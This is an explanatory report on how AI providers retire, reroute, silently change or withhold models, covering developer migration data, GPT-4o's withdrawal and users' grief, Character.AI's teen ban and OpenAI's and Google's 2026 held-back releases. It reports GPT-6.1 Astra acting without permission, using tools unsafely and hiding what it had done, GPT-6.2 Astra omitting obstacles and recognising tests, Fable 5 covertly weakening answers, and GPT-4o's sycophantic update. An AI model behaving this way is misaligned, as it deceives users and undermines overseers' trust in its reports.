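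Google has changed its plans quickly. On 18 September 2026 it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said it would keep serving them until further notice. Just over six weeks later it gave developers 29 days to stop using two of them, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements. Google is due to withdraw Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December 2026, nine weeks after its release and with two weeks' notice.

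Many developers can still depend on a model when it is withdrawn, even if its provider can point to a tiny market share. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing a single name. AI companies typically announced a retirement after eleven months, when the model had a fortieth of its peak share of revenue. But the market was growing so fast that a leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8% to 39% less than it had soon after launch, depending on which models count as leading. A model's share may fall more slowly elsewhere, because switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter.

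### Most developers moved after the shutdown

Kim studied when applications stopped using retired models. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps each saved change with its date and a short message. Kim searched these messages for the names of retired models alongside words such as "deprecated" and "migrate". The search found 22,555 changes in 17,703 projects from 2024 to 2026, and Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 3,933 cases the model had already shut down, so Kim could tell from the date of the change whether the developer had switched in time.

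Two people then independently read a sample of 300 matched changes. Only 62% were real moves away from a retired model, and the rest were other edits, such as updates to a list of models. These false matches were more common before shutdown than after, which made developers seem to move earlier than they did. After Kim corrected for this, the share of moves made after shutdown rose from 72% to 82%.

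A late change doesn't always mean that something broke. The two readers classed 40% of the late moves they judged real as repairs to software in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up. Some of those projects had probably stopped using the model already, or nobody was running them. So roughly a third of all moves were clearly emergency repairs. That is still a lot, given that the providers had announced the shutdowns in advance. The repairs weren't quick either, since only 9% of late changes came within a week of the shutdown and 55% within three months.

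When an application failed, often a feature stopped with an error. In about 8% of real moves the application hid the error, for example by showing users an apology written as if it came from the chatbot. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. Sometimes changing the model name wasn't enough, because the new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted. In a few cases the developer had tied the application to one dated version to keep its behaviour the same, and it failed when that version was withdrawn.

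Most repairs were small, but not all. The table gives the median for each kind of application:

| What the application did | Share of applications | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sent prompts to the model | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Let the model use tools or work as an agent | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Searched documents to give the model material | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Used a model that the customer had trained further | 2% | 14 | 693 |

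Line counts don't include the work of checking that the new model does the job as well as the old one. Many developers may have skipped this check, since only 4.5% of the messages mentioned an evaluation or a set of tests.

Experience and popularity made little difference. Well-known projects moved as late as obscure ones. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of moves were late both the first time and afterwards, though repairs came sooner in the later retirements. Even software designed to switch easily between models was late 70% of the time.

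Only 8% of developers who named their new model had switched providers, and another 16% had added a second provider. Kim concludes that providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice. They also seem to lose few customers when they give short notice, so they have little commercial reason to give more.

### Would more notice have helped?

Kim's comparison of providers suggests that longer notice would reduce late moves. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and 89% of moves were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's models and 64% for Google's. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots that keep track of a conversation, only 13% of moves were late.

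The individual retirements make the pattern look weaker. These shares are from before the correction for false matches, so they differ a little from the ones above:

| Retired model or interface | Days' notice | Moves after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
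| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

With about six months' notice, the late share ranged from 59% to 97%, which overlaps almost completely with the results for two months' notice. Much of the evidence that notice works comes from the Assistants API.

Kim also fitted a statistical model to the individual code changes. It uses odds, meaning the number of late moves for each one made in time. The weighted coefficient on the logarithm of the notice period is −1.36, which gives this rule:

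new odds = old odds × (new notice ÷ old notice)^−1.36

Start with 89% late at 60 days. That is 89 late moves for every 11 in time, or odds of about 8.1.

- At 180 days the notice is three times as long. Three to the power −1.36 is about 0.22, so the odds fall to 1.8, and just under 65% of moves are late.
- At 365 days the notice is about six times as long. The odds fall to 0.69, and about 41% are late.

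The observed figure for a year's notice was 13%, far below the predicted 41%. One reason is that the Assistants API was an interface, not a model. Leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which gave developers a reason to plan. They also had more than a year's warning, because OpenAI had said in March 2025, five months before the formal notice, that it intended to retire the interface in 2026. Using 17 months in the rule instead of 12 lowers the prediction to about 30%.

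The 13% is probably also too low, because Kim's data end in September 2026, only about a month after the shutdown. Across the whole study, 27% of late moves came within a month of a shutdown. If people leaving the Assistants API were equally slow, the late share would eventually reach about 36%, close to what the rule predicts.

The coefficient is less certain than its small margin of error suggests. It is based on thousands of code changes but only about a dozen retirements, and most of those with short notice were Anthropic's, so a difference between the companies' customers could look like an effect of notice. The study also covers only public code changes whose commit messages named the retired model. It misses abandoned projects, which may have broken for good, and provides little evidence about large companies' private software, where a change may need weeks of approval.

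Most applications needed about six new lines, so the work can't have taken months. Longer notice probably helps them mainly by giving the news more time to reach someone who will act on it. Providers send emails, but Kim found developers who learned of a retirement from the resulting error, and notes that the account that receives the emails may belong to a contractor. Kim suggests putting a warning in the model's responses, so that it reaches the running software, and adding a check that stops developers from releasing code that names a model close to retirement. Either could keep more applications working than another month of notice would.

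A firm date may matter too. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. Developers stopped using it at a nearly constant rate from February to July, with no rush before either date. Repairs didn't surge after the shutdown either, so perhaps Google switched the model off gradually, or few of these projects needed it.

### Sending requests to a newer model

Since 1 December 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the newer model's prices, so some applications keep working instead of suddenly failing. Requests that use a discontinued setting still fail. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that rerouting is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an obvious error on the first day, while a rerouted application may keep running without anyone noticing that its answers have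 changed.

The objection is strong for software that someone has carefully tested with one model, such as a program that sorts patients' messages by urgency, but weaker for ordinary applications. In Kim's study, 93% of developers made much the same switch by hand, changing the model's name and leaving the structure of their code alone. Rerouting also keeps old versions of phone apps working for people who haven't updated them. Providers could let each customer choose in advance between a substitute model and an error.

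### When no substitute will do

Researchers often need the same model they used before. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early family of code-writing models that shares its name with the company's current programming product. Researchers had used Codex in many published experiments. A newer model could also write programs, but they couldn't use it to check results obtained with Codex. After researchers complained, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available through its research programme, but other developers still had to move to another model.

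A company can make this kind of exception cheaply, since a few approved researchers send far fewer requests than the public. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models interrupts ongoing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to make old ones available again someday, but that doesn't help a researcher who has to finish an experiment this year.

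### Changes that users can't see

A provider can also remove some of a model's capabilities without renaming it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was open about the model's limits on biology and cybersecurity but treated some work on advanced AI differently. If someone asked for help with the systems used to train large models, for example, Fable 5 could give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic had described this limit in the model's 319-page safety document, where it also wrote that the limit was "not visible to the user". It expected about 0.03% of traffic to be affected.

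Hiding a limit like this gives determined users less reason to rephrase the request or go to another company, but it leaves honest users unable to tell a weakened answer from the model's best attempt. They may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. The secrecy also casts doubt on far more than 300 answers in a million, since anyone working on AI might wonder whether theirs was one of them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science", and people who usually support Anthropic's safety work objected too.

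Anthropic apologised the next day. It kept the limits but made them visible, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It would now openly send the affected requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and give developers using the API a reason for each refusal. Anthropic also warned that the change might cause more mistaken blocks while it refined the classifiers.

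Fable 5's limit became known because Anthropic had written it down. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how easily outsiders could discover changes to a model already in use. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users without a public notice tying it to a particular version and date. The change can be a new safety classifier or new hidden instructions, even if the underlying model stays the same.

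Nine AI companies earned an average of 44% of the available points on 29 questions about their public documents and APIs, with OpenAI at 62% and Meta at 22%. Eight of the nine published release notes, but fewer than half documented how existing versions had changed, and only two marked changes that affected safety. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one described in its safety tests. Six had terms of service that restricted or could discourage independent testing.

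These scores measure how much companies disclose, not how often they make silent changes. One person did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence. Better disclosure is possible. Replicate, which hosts models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later check that nothing has changed.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure:

- If a change gives the model a new dangerous ability or shifts its test results beyond a set threshold, the company repeats its safety evaluation.
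- If the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts drift far enough, the company updates its documents.
- If the company changes a component such as a classifier, the hidden instructions or a tool, it records this publicly within a fixed time.

The thresholds are left open, and a company could tune its model to pass a known set of prompts. Publishing every detail of a new classifier could also help attackers evade it. But a company could tell developers in a short entry that a certain kind of request now goes to a different model. This would explain why their software had changed without revealing how the classifier works.

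### Notice when the model is dangerous

Everything so far favours long notice, but a dangerous capability can do harm throughout the notice period, and attackers can learn from the announcement how long they have left. Adobe could give three and a half years' notice for Flash partly because it kept patching it. OpenAI makes an exception for safety, promising only as much notice as is reasonably possible, and Microsoft reserves the right to retire models on its cloud service in an emergency.

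Interim restrictions can make a longer notice period safer. Suppose attackers use a model to defraud 20 people a month. Over a six-month notice period, they would defraud 120 people. If the provider adds a classifier on the first day that stops 90% of these attempts, and the attackers find no way round it, they would defraud 12. The provider then has to weigh the harm to those 12 people against the harm of immediately cutting off everyone who depends on the model. If the classifier fails, the provider can still withdraw the model earlier than planned.

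OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service in stages, though it gave no safety reason for doing so. Fine-tuning lets customers train a model further on their own examples. In May 2026 OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it. In July it closed it to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, and in January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from training new ones. Models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. Withdrawing a risky feature in this order would keep out new users, including attackers, while existing customers prepared to leave. It wouldn't stop an attacker who was already an active customer, so the provider would also need to watch for misuse and close the accounts responsible.

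The provider also has to reach the other companies that offer the same model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service scheduled it to run for another 143 days. That extra time is welcome in a routine retirement, but in an emergency it would leave attackers able to exploit the model.

If a classifier can't contain the danger, the provider can send everyone's requests to a safer model the same day and say so in each response. Judging by Kim's figures, that would keep many of the simplest applications running. Applications built on fine-tuned models would be disrupted most, because the substitute wouldn't have the same fine-tuning. The provider could let the customers who run them keep the old model for a few months if it had checked who they were and could monitor how they used it.

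## What do users lose when a chatbot they rely on is withdrawn?

Most developers can replace a retired model by changing a name in their code, but someone who has talked to the same model every day for a year may not want a replacement, however capable it is. The best-documented example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and some people came to treat it as a friend or partner.

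### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI first withdrew only one version of GPT-4o, an update from April 2025. The changes in that update included using ratings from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably helped make the model more agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

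The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawal was easy because users had used the new version for only a few days and already knew the old one.

OpenAI's checks before the release had missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

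### Removed, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it.

After that, users who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model.

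On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said this was because newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It gave no safety reason. Users kept their old conversations, but OpenAI set them to continue with newer models.

Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but it was not quite the same model ChatGPT users had lost. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). The most recent fixed version left was from November 2024.

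### What the 0.1% leaves out

In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that the 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o each day could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage seems to be of all ChatGPT users, including free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. People who talked to GPT-4o only once or twice a week would be missing from most days' counts.

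As with rarely used browser features, a usage count doesn't measure how much each person loses. Ten million people might slightly prefer an old model's tone and forget about it within a week, while 100,000 others lose what they regard as their closest confidant. The 0.1% figure does show that most people were content with the newer models, or at least didn't bother to switch back.

Wu found that posts with the hashtag #keep4o peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, although far more people had lost the model the previous August. The number of posts doesn't measure how much users lost, because by February the campaign had had six months to organise.

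### What the Keep4o campaigners wanted

Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag from X, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted them using written definitions. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to sort gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
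|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| The way it talked and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Help with particular tasks, or a shared history of work | 11% |

A post could contain two reasons, so the shares for the reasons add up to more than 100%. Users asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them in 46% of the posts containing a demand. They asked for access to GPT-4o in 42%, and for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%.

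These shares are approximate. Wu has so far checked only the sorting of reasons. Other models and one person repeated it for 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good. Each account wrote about ten posts on average, so committed campaigners count for more than people who complained once.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first nine days of the protest over GPT-4o's removal. Two researchers read 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user ran a creative business with the model as a "partner" and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

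Lai argues that taking away people's choice turned private disappointment into a campaign about rights. Of the 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced", 16 (52%) also made a claim about rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The gap is large, but it comes from very few posts. The two measures may also partly capture the same complaint, since someone who writes "forced" is likely to write about rights.

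### How much distress does a withdrawal cause?

The broadest evidence comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which collected 30 cases in which a company changed or closed an AI product that people used for companionship, half of them for safety, legal or similar reasons. For 19 of these cases, the researchers gathered 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used software to classify each one for signs of anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and other distress. They also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for events that affected everyone.

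After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. The effect was larger when a company took away something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or character. After those disruptions, the change in the odds of suicidal expression was about 1.5 times as high as after others.

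These figures describe posts, and don't show how many people became ill or harmed themselves. Distressed users may also post more than usual, or join a forum because of the change. Except where people had lost access altogether, the researchers included only cases that had already drawn complaints, so changes that nobody minded are mostly missing.

Users seem to be more attached to products made for companionship. *AI Gossip* (2025) recounts that Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play without warning in February 2023, then restored some of it for paying users after an outcry. A study described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found more sadness and more signs of poor mental health in Reddit posts about the removal than in posts about the switch to GPT-5. The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about various losses. Users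 expected to mourn only a pet more than their AI companion, which ranked above a favourite app, car or game character.

### What the lawsuits allege

Some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, while others sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT had told them or their relatives. In *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026), a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour, leading to a suicide attempt. The article's tags link the case to GPT-4o. A mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026).

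The number of cases is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Many of these suits are about ChatGPT or OpenAI's conduct in general, so they can't all be attributed to GPT-4o.

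The claims on the two sides rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Who makes it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o relieved anxiety or depression | Some of its users | Their own accounts, which nobody has checked |
| Losing GPT-4o caused grief | Some of its users | Their posts, which several studies have analysed |
| ChatGPT contributed to deaths and suicide attempts | Plaintiffs | Allegations that a court would have to test |
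| The April 2025 update encouraged anger and impulsive acts | OpenAI | The company's own review of a version it withdrew within days |

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI was acknowledging that the older model had a problem, but the comparison doesn't establish that GPT-4o caused any particular death. Nobody knows how many people GPT-4o helped or harmed, so we can't subtract one group's losses from the other's.

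### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created. The company faced lawsuits from families, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. On 29 October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat within four weeks, as Fortune (2025) reported:

1. Teenagers could at first chat for up to two hours a day.
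2. The company lowered this limit over the following weeks.
3. On 25 November it ended open-ended chat for them altogether.

Teenagers banned from Character.AI's chats could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The main replacement was Stories, a format like a choose-your-own-adventure book (Roth, 2025, *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats*). Stories suits teenagers who used the app to make up adventures, but those who used it to talk about a bad day at school have lost more.

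In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion apps, one user wrote that an app had helped with their mental health until an age limit shut them out. Others wanted companies to block only sexual content. But another teenager described a chatbot that continued with sexual language after learning the user was underage, so this narrower limit would need better filters than that chatbot had.

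#### Where did they go?

The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI planned to combine its own age-checking model with outside services such as Persona, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban but that the age checks raised questions. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (April 2026) described the company's enforcement as weak and said users could easily give false ages. Its evidence that young people still got in was anecdotal and came mainly from their activity on TikTok.

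Nobody seems to have followed a group of teenagers through the ban, so we don't know how many stopped using chatbots, lied about their age or moved to another app. *What Parents Can See* (2026) found that Character.AI was still the product teenagers on Reddit named most often, in 62% of the posts that named one. But a teenager might name it because they missed it, and posts written before the ban wouldn't show where anyone went afterwards.

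The ban may have moved some harm elsewhere, as the restriction on Office macros did. A teenager who switched to an app with weaker safeguards might be worse off than before.

### Is attachment a reason to keep a model?

One reason to keep a model is that some users say it helps them. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought some isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also expected some users to grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. If nobody has shown that a model is harming these users, withdrawing it causes them a known loss and may not benefit them.

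The opposing view is that attachment is part of the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to resist its retirement. The April 2025 update gives this some support, because users in the trial liked a version that OpenAI soon judged unsafe, and the behaviour they liked was also what could harm them. Flash's security flaws, by contrast, didn't make its games more enjoyable.

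However, this reply would also count against pets and good therapists, since people become attached to them and would protest if someone took them away. Strong attachment doesn't show whether a relationship is good or harmful. To find out, researchers would need to know how people fared with the model and how they were doing several months after losing it. Do and colleagues followed forums for only 14 days, which is long enough to detect a shock but not to tell whether people ended up better off.

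Users' attachment to a model should influence how a company withdraws it more than whether it does. Attachment is a poor reason to keep running a model that encourages users to harm themselves. The distress that withdrawal will cause is a much stronger reason to wait, or to keep the old model available, when the company only wants to save money.

### Making the loss easier

Companies can ease different parts of the loss by withdrawing a chatbot gradually, letting people keep their conversations and offering support to those who are distressed.

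#### More time

Gradual withdrawal gives people time to find other support and say goodbye. In an experiment cited by Do and colleagues, people warned that an AI interaction would end felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly. In the researchers' own data, poorly announced changes weren't followed by a larger immediate rise in distress, but signs of depression grew faster in the days afterwards. This is weak evidence about how much notice people need, because there were only 19 cases and a week's notice counted as adequate.

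GPT-4o's return gave paying users six more months, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends a period in which the old and new models run side by side. But without an end date, extra time can encourage people to hope the company will change its mind. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is a close reading of about 800 posts from forums on AI relationships. People who thought a change was reversible often kept trying to repair their companion, while those who thought it was final were more likely to reflect on the loss and move on. This pattern may partly reflect who keeps posting, since people who move on may stop, but it is still a reason to announce the end date when restoring a model.

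Before the ban, Character.AI's two-hour limit reduced the time teenagers spent with its characters, but a dangerous conversation can take much less than two hours.

#### A copy of the conversations

An export lets people keep advice, stories and memories, but not the model that wrote them. Some users load their old conversations into another chatbot to recreate the companion. One person in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study kept trying this even though each new version failed, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Others were happier with the result. A companion rebuilt elsewhere may also lack protections that the original company had added.

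Do and colleagues found that loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help with the change. Relative to the earlier trend, the odds of a post expressing loneliness were about 1.5 times as high as when companies did offer help. They counted exports, refunds, continued access to an old model, farewell conversations and mental health resources all as help, so we can't tell which of these made a difference. Companies that offer help may also handle the rest of the change more carefully.

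#### Support for people in distress

Support is probably most useful in the first days. By Do and colleagues' central estimates, the rise in stress would wear off in about two weeks, though the rate of decline is uncertain. A message with a crisis line could reach users during that time, but it can't replace a chatbot they talked to every night. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose companion chatbots that have a planned ending from the start and encourage users to practise what they have learned with other people. These are design sketches, and nobody has yet tested whether they reduce grief.

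A company also has to work out who might need help. *The GPT-4o Shock* suggests estimating attachment from signs such as sustained daily use, or from voluntary surveys, rather than by reading private conversations. Judging by usage alone would produce mistakes, because a programmer who works with a model all day could look much like someone who has nobody else to talk to.

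## Can one company withdraw a capability alone?

A company that withdraws a capability alone loses income and may prevent little of the harm, because users and attackers can go to a rival that still offers it. A teenager who lost Character.AI's open-ended chat, for example, could install another companion app the same evening. In 2026 OpenAI and Google held products back anyway, though mostly before anyone depended on them.

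### Why each company is tempted to keep supplying

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell chatbots that can find flaws in software, and criminals use this feature to break into computers. Customers pay a total of $10 million a month for the feature. The companies split this if both supply the feature, and a sole supplier gets all of it. But each company that supplies it costs A and B $4 million a month each, because the break-ins make customers distrust AI products in general and lead governments to impose expensive rules.

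If both supply, each earns 5 and loses 8. If only A supplies, A earns 10 and loses 4, while B earns nothing and also loses 4. In millions of dollars a month:

| | B withdraws | B supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **A withdraws** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 6 |
| **A supplies** | A: 6, B: −4 | A: −3, B: −3 |

Both companies prefer withdrawing the capability together (0) to supplying it together (−3). But A does better by supplying it no matter what B does. A gets 6 instead of 0 if B withdraws, and −3 instead of −4 if B supplies. B is in the same position, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and without an agreement both companies supply.

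These numbers are invented, and real ones could lead to a different result. Legal liability would change them if courts made each supplier compensate its own victims. If liability were $2 million a month, a company whose rival supplies the feature would lose $4 million a month by withdrawing and $5 million by staying, so it would do better to withdraw. But a sole supplier would still make $4 million a month, and liability would have to exceed $6 million a month to deter it. Moderate liability may therefore leave one company as the only supplier.

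The companies have a common interest in withdrawing the feature because they share a reputation. If the public blamed only the company at fault, each would make a profit of 1 when both supplied the feature, and they would have no reason to withdraw it, although the victims would suffer just as much.

It also matters whether customers leave. Suppose four fifths of the people who pay for the feature would keep paying for the rest of the chatbot, so a company that withdraws the feature keeps $4 million in revenue. If its rival withdraws too, the company makes $4 million, compared with $2 million if it supplied the feature alone. If its rival supplies the feature, the company breaks even by withdrawing and loses $3 million by supplying it too. Each company would then withdraw whatever the other did, without needing an agreement.

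Open-weight models weaken the case for withdrawal. Once anyone can download one with the same capability, attackers can use that instead, and the two companies would give up income to prevent very little harm. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, so withdrawing a new capability may protect people only for those months. That can still be worthwhile if software makers use the time to fix flaws.

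The companies also face this choice repeatedly. If A supplies the feature while B holds back, A gains 6 in the first month. If B then follows, A loses 3 in every later month, and by the fourth month it is worse off than if it had held back. Companies that expect to compete for years therefore have a reason to hold back, as long as each can see what the other is supplying. That isn't always easy to see, as the difference between Grok's public account and its private app showed.

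### What OpenAI and Google held back in 2026

A company can withhold a capability before release or withdraw it afterwards. Withholding is much easier, because nobody has built anything on the product and customers still have the previous version. The three best-known decisions of 2026 were all of this kind:

| Product | What the company did | Main concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's adult mode | Shelved it in March | Age checks, illegal content, emotional dependence | OpenAI planned research and set no date |
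| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled it on 28 September | Deception and unauthorised actions | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Limited it to vetted security experts on 30 September | Misuse by hackers | General release on 13 October |

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It dropped that plan because the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

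Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 had got worse in two areas, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). It did poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, and it tended to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to hide what it had and hadn't done. A user who gave such a model access to email and files might not find out what had gone wrong.

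OpenAI's customers kept what they already had because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, but OpenAI risked losing them to competitors. Reece expected the news to disappoint people whom the price and quality of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had already drawn away. There is no sign that a rival delayed anything in response. Google limited Argon two days later but gave a different reason.

The delay was short. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company published a safety report on a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the cancellation. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

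It is less clear whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's safety report. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have reversed much of the decline that stopped GPT-6.1. But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles one of the original complaints. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

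Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, had anticipated this difficulty the day after the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the cause.

#### Gemini 4 Argon

Google planned only a short delay before releasing Argon to the public. Its 30 September announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described the model as "rolling out soon". Google first gave it to vetted cybersecurity experts and offered the US government early access (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had earlier limited Claude Mythos in a similar way (B.T., *Google begrænser adgang til AI-model af sikkerhedshensyn*, 2026). Early access lets defenders look for flaws before attackers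 have the same tool.

The head start lasted 13 days. Google then released Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers, at half its later price until the end of November, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). It also opened its cyber defence programme to hundreds more partners. Thirteen days is enough to find some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install a fix. Google was also under commercial pressure. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes Google as trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays.

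#### The adult mode

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults. The company postponed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several problems:

- OpenAI's system for estimating a user's age was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for minors, the system would let in 100,000 of every million who tried.
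- When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also described illegal acts, and the engineers found these hard to filter out.
- Advisers feared that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths.
- Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for a product that could damage the company's name.

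In terms of the payoff table, OpenAI risked a lot of liability and damage to its reputation for little gain, and most of its customers would stay without the feature, so it could stop alone without losing much. But stopping alone did little to make explicit chatbots less available, since smaller companies under less scrutiny already offered them.

In the same week, OpenAI also closed Sora, its video generator. This was a true withdrawal because people were already using Sora, and it cost OpenAI a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, whose characters users would have been able to put in their videos. OpenAI's reason was that Sora used too much computing for the revenue it brought in, so we can't infer from the closure whether a company would accept such a loss for safety.

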